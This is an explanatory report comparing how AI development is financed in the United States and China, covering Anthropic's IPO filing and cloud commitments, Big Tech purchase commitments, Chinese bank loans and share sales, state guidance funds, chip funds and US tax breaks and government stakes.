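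Anthropic filed to list on the Nasdaq on 26 October, as the technology analyst Parekh reported. An American company must publish its accounts and the main risks to its business before selling shares to the public, so outsiders could see Anthropic's finances in detail for the first time. Its revenue had overtaken its spending on computing power by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its revenue. It owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for cloud capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). By early November, it had committed to spend about $895 billion across all its suppliers (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments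 equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing very fast or keep finding investors.

Some of the money AI developers raise comes from their own suppliers, such as Google and Amazon, which both own shares in Anthropic. A supplier can invest in a developer, which uses the cash to buy the supplier's chips or cloud services, and the supplier then reports the purchase as revenue. Economists call this circular financing. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips.

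Critics worry that these deals make demand look stronger than it is. Nvidia's sales to a company it has just paid are weaker evidence of demand than its other sales. The Microsoft deal suggests a limit to this criticism, because even if Anthropic spent all $15 billion on Microsoft's cloud, the money would cover only a third of the $44.9 billion Anthropic now owes Microsoft. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

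The Federal Reserve is more concerned about what happens if AI disappoints. In a downturn, a chip designer that has invested in its customers and guaranteed their loans would lose sales, see its investments fall in value and have to pay its customers' lenders at about the same time. The Fed warned that these companies' exposure may be much larger than their reported debts suggest, according to Yicai.

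### Three trillion dollars of promises

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). The Federal Reserve reached a similar total for seven companies, and the Wall Street Journal for nine. All three lists include these five companies, so the totals overlap and should not be added together.

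Much of the $3 trillion consists of purchase commitments, which are agreements to buy equipment, electricity or buildings that suppliers will provide later. As with leases, the cost appears on the balance sheet only on delivery, and the biggest buyers count their commitments differently, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Alphabet has the largest commitments, at $924 billion at the end of September. It had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations, bringing the total to more than five years of capex at its 2026 rate. Some of the total will pay for chips that Alphabet intends to resell.

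These promises differ from debt because a company usually pays for a purchase only when the supplier delivers, whereas a borrower has already spent the money it owes. After a claim that the five companies were hiding $1.65 trillion of debt spread widely in July 2026, Leung checked their filings in *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (2026). He found about $430 billion of actual debt. The $1.65 trillion consisted of leases that had not started and contracts for future purchases, all of which the companies had disclosed. Some of these payments are due within a year and others as much as 30 years later.

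Leung nevertheless treats the commitments as binding, and they make the spending hard to reverse. A company can cut capex it has only forecast, but a "take-or-pay" contract obliges it to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. A company that needed to save money would have to negotiate with its suppliers, find someone else to use the capacity or pay for data centres it didn't need.

Companies often commit to spending because other companies have promised to buy from them. Google has signed contracts for equipment and power partly because Anthropic has promised to buy computing capacity from it. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would lose some of the revenue it was counting on but would still owe its own suppliers. Google could probably afford to wait for other customers, but data center developers that borrowed heavily to build for a single tenant would have less time to find a new one.

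## Where do Chinese companies get the money?

Chinese technology companies, like American ones, fund most of their AI spending from their own business, but their profits are smaller. When profits run short, they raise money mainly from banks and shareholders. They only occasionally turn to bond investors, who have supplied most of the outside money in the United States. Chinese AI developers have little income and depend on selling shares.

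The companies in Rhodium Group's survey fall into four groups that raise money differently: internet companies, Huawei and the state telecoms operators, AI developers, and independent data-centre operators. The survey does not include ByteDance, which may be spending more than any company it covers.

### Shopping, games and advertising

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. They spent 208 billion yuan on capex in those six months, so cash from their ordinary business still covered about nine-tenths of it.

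The shortfall grew quickly in the third quarter. Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), and Tencent's was minus 69.1 billion. Their combined shortfall in those three months was more than six times that of all three companies in the previous six months.

Tencent's free cash flow of negative 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter makes its business look weaker than it is, because the company made large prepayments for computing power. After those prepayments, its operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan, while it paid 65.1 billion for capex, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). But Tencent also prepaid about 51 billion yuan in the second quarter, so these payments are starting to look like a regular cost.

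Alibaba's cloud and chip business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the third quarter, but its AI laboratory and applications lost 10.5 billion, partly because the Qwen chatbot is expensive to run. The company's net profit tripled to 64.5 billion yuan, largely because shares it owns in other companies rose in value. It can't pay for servers with that gain unless it sells the shares.

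Both companies have large savings. Alibaba (2026) reported 474.5 billion yuan ($70 billion) in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, and Tencent had 511 billion yuan, according to *中国最有钱的几大公司，突然拼命借钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects positive cash flow in the second half of 2028. If Alibaba kept losing cash at the third-quarter rate until then, it would use up about 276 billion yuan, well over half of its June savings. The losses could be larger, because Wu expects the heaviest spending in 2027 and early 2028. He said that new export rules on computing power may lead Alibaba to reduce its long-term data-centre plans, which would save cash but leave it with less computing power to sell.

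### Why household spending matters

In 2025 the large Chinese cloud companies earned 57% of their revenue from shopping, entertainment and advertising tied to domestic consumption, according to Rhodium figures in Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026). When Chinese households spend less, merchants sell less and pay these companies less in fees and advertising. The companies then compete harder for customers, often with discounts, and have less profit left to buy chips.

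Alibaba is the clearest case. The fees it collects from merchants fell 7% in the June quarter, though they rose 1% on a like-for-like basis, which excludes a change in how it accounts for marketing support. *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), Alibaba's Chinese-language results, attributes the slowdown mainly to weaker sales. The profits of Alibaba's e-commerce group had already fallen 44% in the year to March, mostly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan, two rivals in online shopping and food delivery. In a report summarised by Caixin (2026), Moody's also points to competition from PDD, Kuaishou and ByteDance's Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. So some of the money Alibaba has lost may now be paying for ByteDance's data centres.

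Tencent also depends on household spending, but its main businesses are holding up. In the third quarter, its domestic games revenue rose 11% and its advertising revenue rose 19%, partly because AI helped it choose which advertisements to show, according to Tencent's results announcement (2026). Its paying subscribers fell from 265 million to 253 million. Gross profit rose 7%, but operating profit fell 7% because general and administrative costs, which include research, grew by nearly 10 billion yuan. Spending on new technology has therefore hurt Tencent's profits more than cautious consumers have.

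Cloud computing doesn't yet make up the difference the way it does for Amazon. Alibaba's cloud business had a 10% profit margin in the first half of 2026, on a measure that leaves out some costs, compared with 39% for Amazon's and 34% for Google's. Rhodium didn't expect a recovery in the wider economy to help much either. In *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (February 2026), it predicted that interest-rate cuts and extra government borrowing would bring only temporary relief from falling prices and stagnation.

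### Banks, bonds and new shares

Chinese internet companies and AI developers raised outside money in several ways in 2026.

| Company | Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Loan from nearly 30 banks | $29.6 billion | Reported; not publicly confirmed by late September |
| Alibaba | New shares | HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) | Completed in August |
| DeepSeek | Private share sale | $7.4 billion | Reported in June |
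| Meituan | New shares | HK$37.6 billion ($4.8 billion) | Completed |
| Tencent | Bonds | $2.45 billion and 15 billion yuan (about $4.7 billion in all) | Completed in June |
| Biren, Zhipu and MiniMax | Hong Kong listings | about $1.9 billion in all | Completed in January |

Chinese companies prefer to borrow from banks even though bonds can be slightly cheaper. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while Tencent and Baidu paid about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds. The five big American companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Rhodium's explanation is that banks require less public disclosure than bond investors do, and that Chinese banks like data centres as collateral.

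Some Chinese AI companies sell bonds, so Rhodium slightly overstates the case when it concludes that they have "not yet turned to bond financing". Bloomberg's *Tencent, Baidu Sell Record Dim Sum Bonds for Cheap Funding* (2025) reports that the two companies sold 23.4 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) of yuan bonds outside mainland China in 2025. Tencent sold more yuan bonds in June 2026, some of which fall due in 2056, but it hasn't said the money is for AI. The amounts are small by American standards. Meta sold $25 billion of bonds at once in April. Moody's expects Chinese companies to increase their bond sales somewhat.

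*AI浪潮下“烧钱”堆算力 中美科技巨头资本逻辑迥异* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, quotes an anonymous former finance chief of a listed company explaining why the three largest companies raised money in different ways. Alibaba already had relatively high debts, so investors might have demanded more interest on new bonds. Tencent had permission to sell more bonds and preferred not to dilute its shareholders. ByteDance has no listed shares to sell, and a loan let its owners keep control.

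Alibaba sold 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each and promised to spend all the proceeds on AI. It was the largest sale of additional shares by any company listed in Hong Kong, according to Huxiu's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026). Alibaba doesn't have to repay this money, which suits data centres because they take years to build and to pay for themselves. But selling shares was more expensive for Alibaba than for Alphabet. Alibaba gave up between 3% and 4% of the company for $10.2 billion, whereas Alphabet gave up about 2% for $84.75 billion. This is partly because Alphabet is a far bigger company, but Moody's notes that investors also pay less for each dollar of a Chinese company's profit.

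### ByteDance's loan

ByteDance's loan would be Asia's second-largest dollar borrowing of 2026. Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said on 7 September that it was finalising the deal. Bloomberg first reported the terms. ByteDance sought $20 billion but raised the amount when banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five.

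The interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark for dollar loans, down from 0.85 points on ByteDance's previous offshore loan, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (2026). On $29.6 billion, that difference saves ByteDance about $50 million a year. ByteDance pledged no assets as security, so Rhodium's point about collateral doesn't apply to this loan. The lenders are relying on income from TikTok and Douyin.

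Its point about disclosure does apply, since nearly 30 banks from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore were willing to lend to a company whose finances the public can't see. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, so two of the largest American banks are helping to finance one of the main Chinese competitors in AI.

ByteDance told lenders that its $29.6 billion loan was for general corporate purposes, but Reuters' sources said it would mainly pay for AI and for projects outside China, according to Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* (2026). ByteDance hasn't disclosed its capex budget. The loan would cover about a year of capital spending at $30 billion a year, the lower of the reported figures, but only about five months at $70 billion.

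### Huawei and the state telecoms operators

Huawei belongs to its employees and has no listed shares, so it relies on borrowing and on what it earns from phones, network equipment and chips. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom have ordinary shareholders, but the central government controls all three. Their customers pay monthly for phone and broadband service, which gives them a steadier income than Alibaba gets from online shopping.

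State ownership makes it hard to say whether an operator's new data centre is a business investment or government policy. Rhodium counts the operators as companies, because the money comes from their customers and lenders rather than a government budget. Counting them as part of the state would make the public share of Chinese AI spending noticeably larger.

### How AI developers raise money

Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), including stock-market listings and later share sales, according to Huxiu's article on the Rhodium report. The data company ITjuzi counted more than 300 billion yuan of funding for Chinese AI companies as a whole in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, as Hu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six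 Months Than All of 2025*. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised over six times as much in one quarter as the four Chinese developers did in eight months.

Global Neighbours argues that American valuations, such as OpenAI's $852 billion in its March funding round, have helped Chinese developers by making investors in China more willing to ignore current losses and bet on a few eventual winners. Investors valued Moonshot at $4 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion in August 2026.

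Developers can't borrow as Alibaba does because they own little that a bank could seize. Most of their value lies in the skills of a few hundred researchers. Chinese banks do lend to smaller technology companies, which owed them 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). Some state-owned banks now offer "token loans" based on how much AI a company runs, but these are typically for several million yuan, according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch 'Token Loans' to Fund AI Firms* (2026). Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, or about 13 million a day, so a typical token loan would cover less than a day of its losses.

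The stock market can provide much more. In January the chip designer Biren raised HK$5.58 billion ($717 million) in Hong Kong, Zhipu HK$4.35 billion ($558 million) and MiniMax HK$4.8 billion ($619 million), according to *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (Zhao, 2026). PitchBook puts Biren's total higher, at $792 million. It attributes the rush of listings to faster approvals for technology companies in Hong Kong, a recovery in share prices there and political tension that discourages Chinese companies from listing in New York.

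Zhipu sold about 8.5% of the company when it went public. By April its share price had risen more than 570%, according to Fortune (2026), so it could have raised the same amount again by selling slightly more than 1%. The higher its share price, the smaller the stake a company has to sell to fund the same research. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, expects China's leading developers to depend heavily on a strong stock market. Shanghai's main technology index fell 43% between late July and late November.

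DeepSeek was an exception until this year. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs a hedge fund called High-Flyer, whose trading profits paid for DeepSeek's research. In June DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) describes this as its first outside funding, but PitchBook lists a $700 million deal in August 2025, so there may have been an earlier one. Some reports suggested that DeepSeek needed a market valuation so it could offer its researchers valuable shares, as rivals were doing.

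The reported terms were unusual. Liang invested 20 billion yuan (almost $3 billion), about 40% of the total. Tencent, JD.com and the battery maker CATL agreed to hold their shares for five years and accepted no voting rights, according to The Information. A national AI investment fund received voting rights and could sell at any time. If this is accurate, the state gained influence over DeepSeek that commercial investors could not get.

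In July, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking more money at a valuation of up to $71 billion and planning to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as since saying that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". This is notable because he has a hedge fund and billions of dollars of new capital, though a founder raising money has reason to emphasise how much he needs it. Wright thinks a shortage of finance will probably limit Chinese AI more than a shortage of chips in the long run.

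Some of the money circulates within the industry, as it does in the United States. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, and Tencent reportedly bought part of DeepSeek. Chinese developers, in turn, spend much of their money renting computing power from the large cloud companies.

### Foreign money

Foreign venture capital has never been a large part of Chinese AI funding, and it has shrunk. Deals with at least one foreign investor made up 9–10% of the value of Chinese AI venture deals at their 2018–2021 peak. The share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025, according to PitchBook. It jumped to 21.6% in the first months of 2026, but foreign investors took part in only 2.9% of deals, so a few very large deals probably account for the jump. PitchBook attributes the longer decline partly to tension over technology and cross-border investment.

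Chinese companies and public bodies have filled some of the gap. Investors linked to the government took part in fewer than 10 AI deals in each year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, most noticeably in chips.

Foreigners still finance Chinese AI in other ways. Sovereign wealth funds bought shares in Alibaba's August sale, and foreign banks joined ByteDance's loan. Companies that list in Hong Kong can attract international investors, while those that list in Shanghai raise money mainly from mainland savers. Gordon finds that companies China regards as national champions tend to choose Shanghai, at least at first, which fits DeepSeek's reported plan. Foreigners can therefore invest more easily in China's internet companies than in those most important to its technological independence.

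### Leased chips

The independent data-centre operators in Rhodium's survey (GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei) are much smaller than the internet companies. In August 2025 GDS and RangeIDC listed China's first public data-centre investment trusts, which let investors buy a share of the rent from finished buildings. The operators can use the proceeds to build more data centres.

Many smaller companies lease their equipment. In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects used finance leases, according to figures from a government research institute cited in the same Huxiu article. A leasing company buys the chips and the operator pays for them in instalments. In a "sale and leaseback", the operator sells chips it already owns to the leasing company, rents them back and spends the cash on more chips.

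This lets a small company grow very fast. Suppose an operator buys 100 million yuan of chips and sells them to a leasing company for 80% of their value. It can spend the 80 million on more chips and sell those for 64 million. If it kept doing this, it would end up with about 500 million yuan of chips, with about 400 million financed by leasing companies. If the chips then lost a fifth of their value, they would be worth only as much as the operator owed.

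A company in Sichuan that used sale and leaseback to buy AI chips has gone bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies took direct losses in the second quarter of 2026. Lessors can take back the equipment when a customer stops paying, but they can't be sure how much they can resell it for, because some chip models lose their value much faster than others.

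## What does each government pay for?

The biggest companies in both China and the United States pay for most of their AI spending with money from their own business, though commentators often call China's AI effort "state-led" and America's "market-led". How well those labels fit depends on who picks the projects, who sets the price of capital (the interest a borrower pays or the stake a company gives up to raise money), and who bears the loss when a project fails. In a fully state-led system the government would do all three, and in a fully market-led one private investors would.

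### From a city's budget to a company's shares

Chinese governments buy stakes in AI companies mainly through guidance funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical fund as a partnership set up by a government agency, which makes the investment decisions and can veto any that don't fit official priorities. The agency contributes money from taxes and land sales, and state-owned companies and state banks usually add more. Beraja and colleagues put the agency's share at more than half, while Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, put it at 20–30% of the fund's target. Either way, most of the money is public, because the other partners are often public bodies too.

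Chinese state money often passes through several funds before it reaches a company. In 2025 China's planning agency and finance ministry launched a national venture fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The fund invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds typically managed by private venture capitalists. A private manager may therefore choose the companies, within industries that ministers have picked.

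Each level adds its own conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, so they often require a company to bring investment to their city. A national fund can in principle wait 15 or 20 years for results, but the companies that receive its money are expected to deliver them within three to five.

The company may also have to give the money back. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause requiring the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, published in 2024, found that state investors are especially likely to insist on these clauses, because an official who loses public money may face a corruption investigation.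 The clauses make buying shares much like making a loan. The state still loses money if neither the company nor the founder can pay, but a Chinese founder who takes public money may carry more of the risk than an American founder who takes private money.

Chinese venture capital has also come to rely heavily on state money. Rhodium Group calculates that government-led funds supplied 41% of the capital in Chinese venture and private-equity funds in 2023, or 78% if state-owned companies are included. Many "private" venture capitalists in China are therefore investing mostly public money.

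Governments announce much larger totals for these funds than they have raised. At the end of 2024, China's guidance funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, 62% of their combined target of 10.39 trillion, by Wang's figures, which leave out funds for public-private infrastructure projects. Committed money isn't necessarily paid in, so the amount available to companies was smaller still. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* put the target at 10.18 trillion yuan at the end of 2021, so it had hardly grown in three years.

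### Does the money find good companies?

Beraja and colleagues, economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford, did the most detailed study of where guidance-fund money goes. They combined two databases of investment deals with China's company registry and identified 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. About 73% of the money went into other funds rather than directly into companies, so the researchers traced ownership through up to four layers of shareholders and linked more than 90% of the money to firms that make or sell something.

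The $912 billion covers every industry the state favours. The $184 billion that Stanford HAI cites for AI firms was 23% of the money invested, and private funds put a similar share (21%) into AI. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study from a Stanford research centre, wrongly describes the AI money as going to 1.4 million firms. That is the number of Chinese firms whose registration mentions AI or a related term, and only 9,623 of them received government investment. Since the related terms include "big data" and "automation", some of the $184 billion probably went to firms that few people would call AI companies.

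Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds are spread more evenly, and poorer provinces have a larger share of them than of AI firms. This could help good companies that coastal investors overlook, especially since China restricts where people can move, but it could also waste money. Luong cites a market research firm's finding that many regions set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies.

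To see whether the government funds chose well, the researchers counted the software products each AI firm had made. At the time of investment, the firms that private funds chose had made on average three times as much software as those that government funds chose. The government-backed firms then increased their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023, faster than the privately backed firms, but they started from a lower base and still produced less in total.

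The study also looked at 4,115 AI firms that received both government and private investment, and in about 71% of cases the government invested first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when public money had arrived through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors respond to the official choice of a particular company, not to the money itself. Investors may see the choice as a sign of quality or of connections in government, and the researchers accept that corruption may play some part.

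The results don't fit the idea that Chinese officials simply waste money on hopeless firms, but, as the researchers say, they don't show that the funds were worth the cost. The number of software products is a weak measure of success, because a product counts whether or not anyone buys it. The data also end in 2023, before DeepSeek's rise and most of the current spending.

### Most of the support goes to chips

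China's Big Fund for semiconductors raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in its third in 2024. The Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of the original money. The third phase alone is nearly as large as the American CHIPS Act, which set aside $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry in 2022.

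MERICS researchers found that the first two phases both spent heavily on chip factories, even though officials had meant the second to fix weaknesses elsewhere in the supply chain. The results are mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chip company, collapsed, but SMIC and the memory-chip maker YMTC became the leading Chinese manufacturers in their fields. Provinces and cities also invest, and a Shenzhen state fund often buys into the same companies as Huawei's investment arm.

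China's public funds for AI companies are much smaller than its chip funds. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which two ministries set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) to invest in areas from computing power to robots and self-driving cars. It is about a sixth the size of the third chip fund and has only a third of what Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised in the first eight months of 2026.

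The state is still a valued investor in AI models. In May, Fortune (2026) named the Big Fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek's first funding round. When the round closed in June, the state investor was the national AI fund, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). The fund was free to sell its shares and was the only investor that didn't have to invest through a partnership controlled by DeepSeek's founder. But DeepSeek can raise large sums elsewhere. In October it raised another $15.9 billion, nearly twice the size of the national AI fund, at a valuation of $90 billion, according to Sacra.

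Chip factories need more public help than AI models do. A factory costs billions, takes years to build and may produce worse chips than a foreign rival for a long time. American export controls also mean that China can't rely on foreign chips. A model developer can learn from published research and open-weight models, and its main cost is renting computers. Private investors will pay for that if they expect to sell their shares at a profit.

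### Computing power

China's local governments help AI developers mainly through computing vouchers, which pay part of the cost of renting AI chips. MERICS researchers found in 2025 that the vouchers typically covered 20–50% of the cost, and that Shenzhen offered the most, up to 500 million yuan a year in total. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and 20 million for vouchers to use AI models, according to 廉 (2026). The city has also set up a 3 billion yuan fund for computing, AI and data companies.

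Vouchers help start-ups but make little difference to large companies. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing power to train its M1 model, so a 50% voucher would have saved it about $270,000. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 160 times Shenzhen's annual voucher budget.

The central government has a much bigger plan for a national computing network, which is meant to connect data centres across the country so that, for example, a company in Shanghai can use computers that run on wind power in Inner Mongolia. By June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A national online marketplace for computing power had more than 10,000 business users.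 The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). At last year's growth rate, China would pass that target around the end of 2027, so officials either expect growth to slow sharply or have set an easy target.

How much of this the state will pay for is unclear, because three official or leaked figures describe different things:

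- **2 trillion yuan for data centres.** Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a draft plan under which long-term government bonds and state funds would supply most of the money. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the data centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. Spending by private companies such as Alibaba would come on top. The plan was still in early discussions in June.
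- **4 trillion yuan for computing networks.** China's planning agency gave this forecast of new direct investment for 2026–2030 in July, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Its spokesperson said that companies would supply most of the money.
- **3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure.** This is the industry ministry's figure for investment by 2030, published in September.

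Of these figures, only the 2 trillion yuan would be mostly public money, and it is the least certain. The planning agency's 4 trillion comes to 800 billion yuan a year, less than the 932 billion that Rhodium Group expects 13 Chinese companies to invest in 2026. Companies may therefore have been planning to spend much of the 4 trillion anyway. Some of it would presumably come from the state telecoms operators, so it isn't all private.

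### A crowded market for models

China's model developers don't follow a central plan. Companies must file public-facing generative AI models with regulators before launch, and these filings show who is building what. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found that private companies had dominated model development and deployment since 2023. State bodies mostly built specialised tools. China Telecom had five models and China Mobile three, while a university's engineering college had made one for civil engineers.

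China's planners probably did not want a single national champion, since they allowed a very large number of companies to compete. By the end of 2025 companies had filed 748 generative AI services at national level, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which uses a wider set of registrations, counted about 2,000 companies. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the rush to build similar models a significant waste of resources.

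Local governments have encouraged the rush to file models. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing one from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for some large models. Dozens of cities pay such rewards, and local officials cite the number of models as evidence of success. Some companies may file a model mainly to collect the reward, which makes the count a poor measure of innovation. The count also leaves out military work, tools that companies use only internally and most updates to existing models. Qian's main finding doesn't depend on the exact total, though, because private companies lead by a wide margin.

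The state usually doesn't control these companies through its shares. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined company constitutions, contracts and policy documents and found that the state is typically a minority shareholder in private AI companies. It may have a board seat or special shares, but the founders run the business. Some older firms are exceptions. According to Luong, a subsidiary of a state-owned electronics group owns 36% of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras and facial-recognition systems.

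Cheng and Lim also accept that not every form of influence appears in public documents. A regulator that can block a model's launch can influence its developer without owning a stake in it. Chinese officials therefore have a great deal of power over what a model may say, but much less over who builds it and how much the developer spends.

### What Washington pays for

The American government spends little directly on AI companies. The AI Action Plan lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, but only Congress can provide new money. Stanford HAI's total for federal AI contracts and grants is about $1.7 billion a year. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year, although the two figures probably cover different kinds of purchases.

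The largest American subsidies come through the tax system. Under a law Congress passed in July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of a server from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers. At the federal tax rate of 21%, it saves $21 million in tax that year, instead of $4.2 million a year if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. The total saving is the same, but having the cash sooner is worth about $2 million if the company would otherwise borrow at 5%.

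This tax break makes capital a little cheaper, and officials have no say over who benefits, so a farmer who buys a tractor gets it too. A profitable company like Google gains immediately, while a developer that makes no profit has no tax to save yet. More than 30 states also compete for data centres by offering tax breaks, much as Chinese cities compete for AI companies.

Chip factories get far more. The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and officials chose which companies received them. TSMC, for example, won up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. Companies can also claim a tax credit for part of the cost of a factory and its equipment if construction begins by the end of 2026. The 2025 law raised this credit from 25% to 35%, so a company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying factory gets back $3.5 billion. Congress didn't cap the credit, so it may cost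 more than the grants.

The US government supports data centres mainly by allowing companies to build them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers could build data centres and power plants. Federal land can be valuable to a company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection, even if the government pays nothing towards construction.

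The military buys from the model developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is what the four biggest American spenders now invest in chips and buildings in about ten hours. Defence work may help a developer win other customers, but it doesn't pay for frontier models.

### Washington as a shareholder

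In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, according to EnkiAI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*. Most of the money came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. In May 2026 the government committed another $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum-computing companies.

The Intel deal looks a lot like an investment by a Chinese guidance fund, since officials picked the company and taxpayers will share in its profits or losses. The main difference is that the US government has less control. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, whereas China's national AI fund reportedly received voting rights in DeepSeek that Tencent did not get.

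American politicians have since discussed taking stakes in AI developers too. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. The next month, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the public a 5% stake.

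At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, nearly five times what the government paid for its Intel shares. The government would get the stake without supplying capital. Investing in AI's *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* describes one version in which companies would give it shares in exchange for federal land, faster energy permits, grid access and security clearances. A Chinese guidance fund gives a company cash that it might not find elsewhere, while an American stake of this kind would mostly give the public a share of a business that private investors had already financed.

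Government support might also change who pays if an AI company fails. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure. With a government guarantee, lenders would charge OpenAI less interest because taxpayers would cover some of the lenders' losses. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* raises the worry that public shareholdings could make AI companies "too big to fail", since a government that owns part of a company has another reason to rescue it.

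### Where the label fits

The label fits some layers of the AI industry much better than others.

| Layer | China | United States | Does "state-led versus market-led" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | State-owned grid companies plan and build | Mostly private utilities; state regulators approve their prices | Mostly |
| Chips | Public funds choose manufacturers and own stakes in them | Companies choose projects; taxpayers may cover a third or more of a factory's cost | Partly |
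| Data centres | Internet companies and state telecoms operators both build | Private companies build, with tax breaks and some federal land | Partly |
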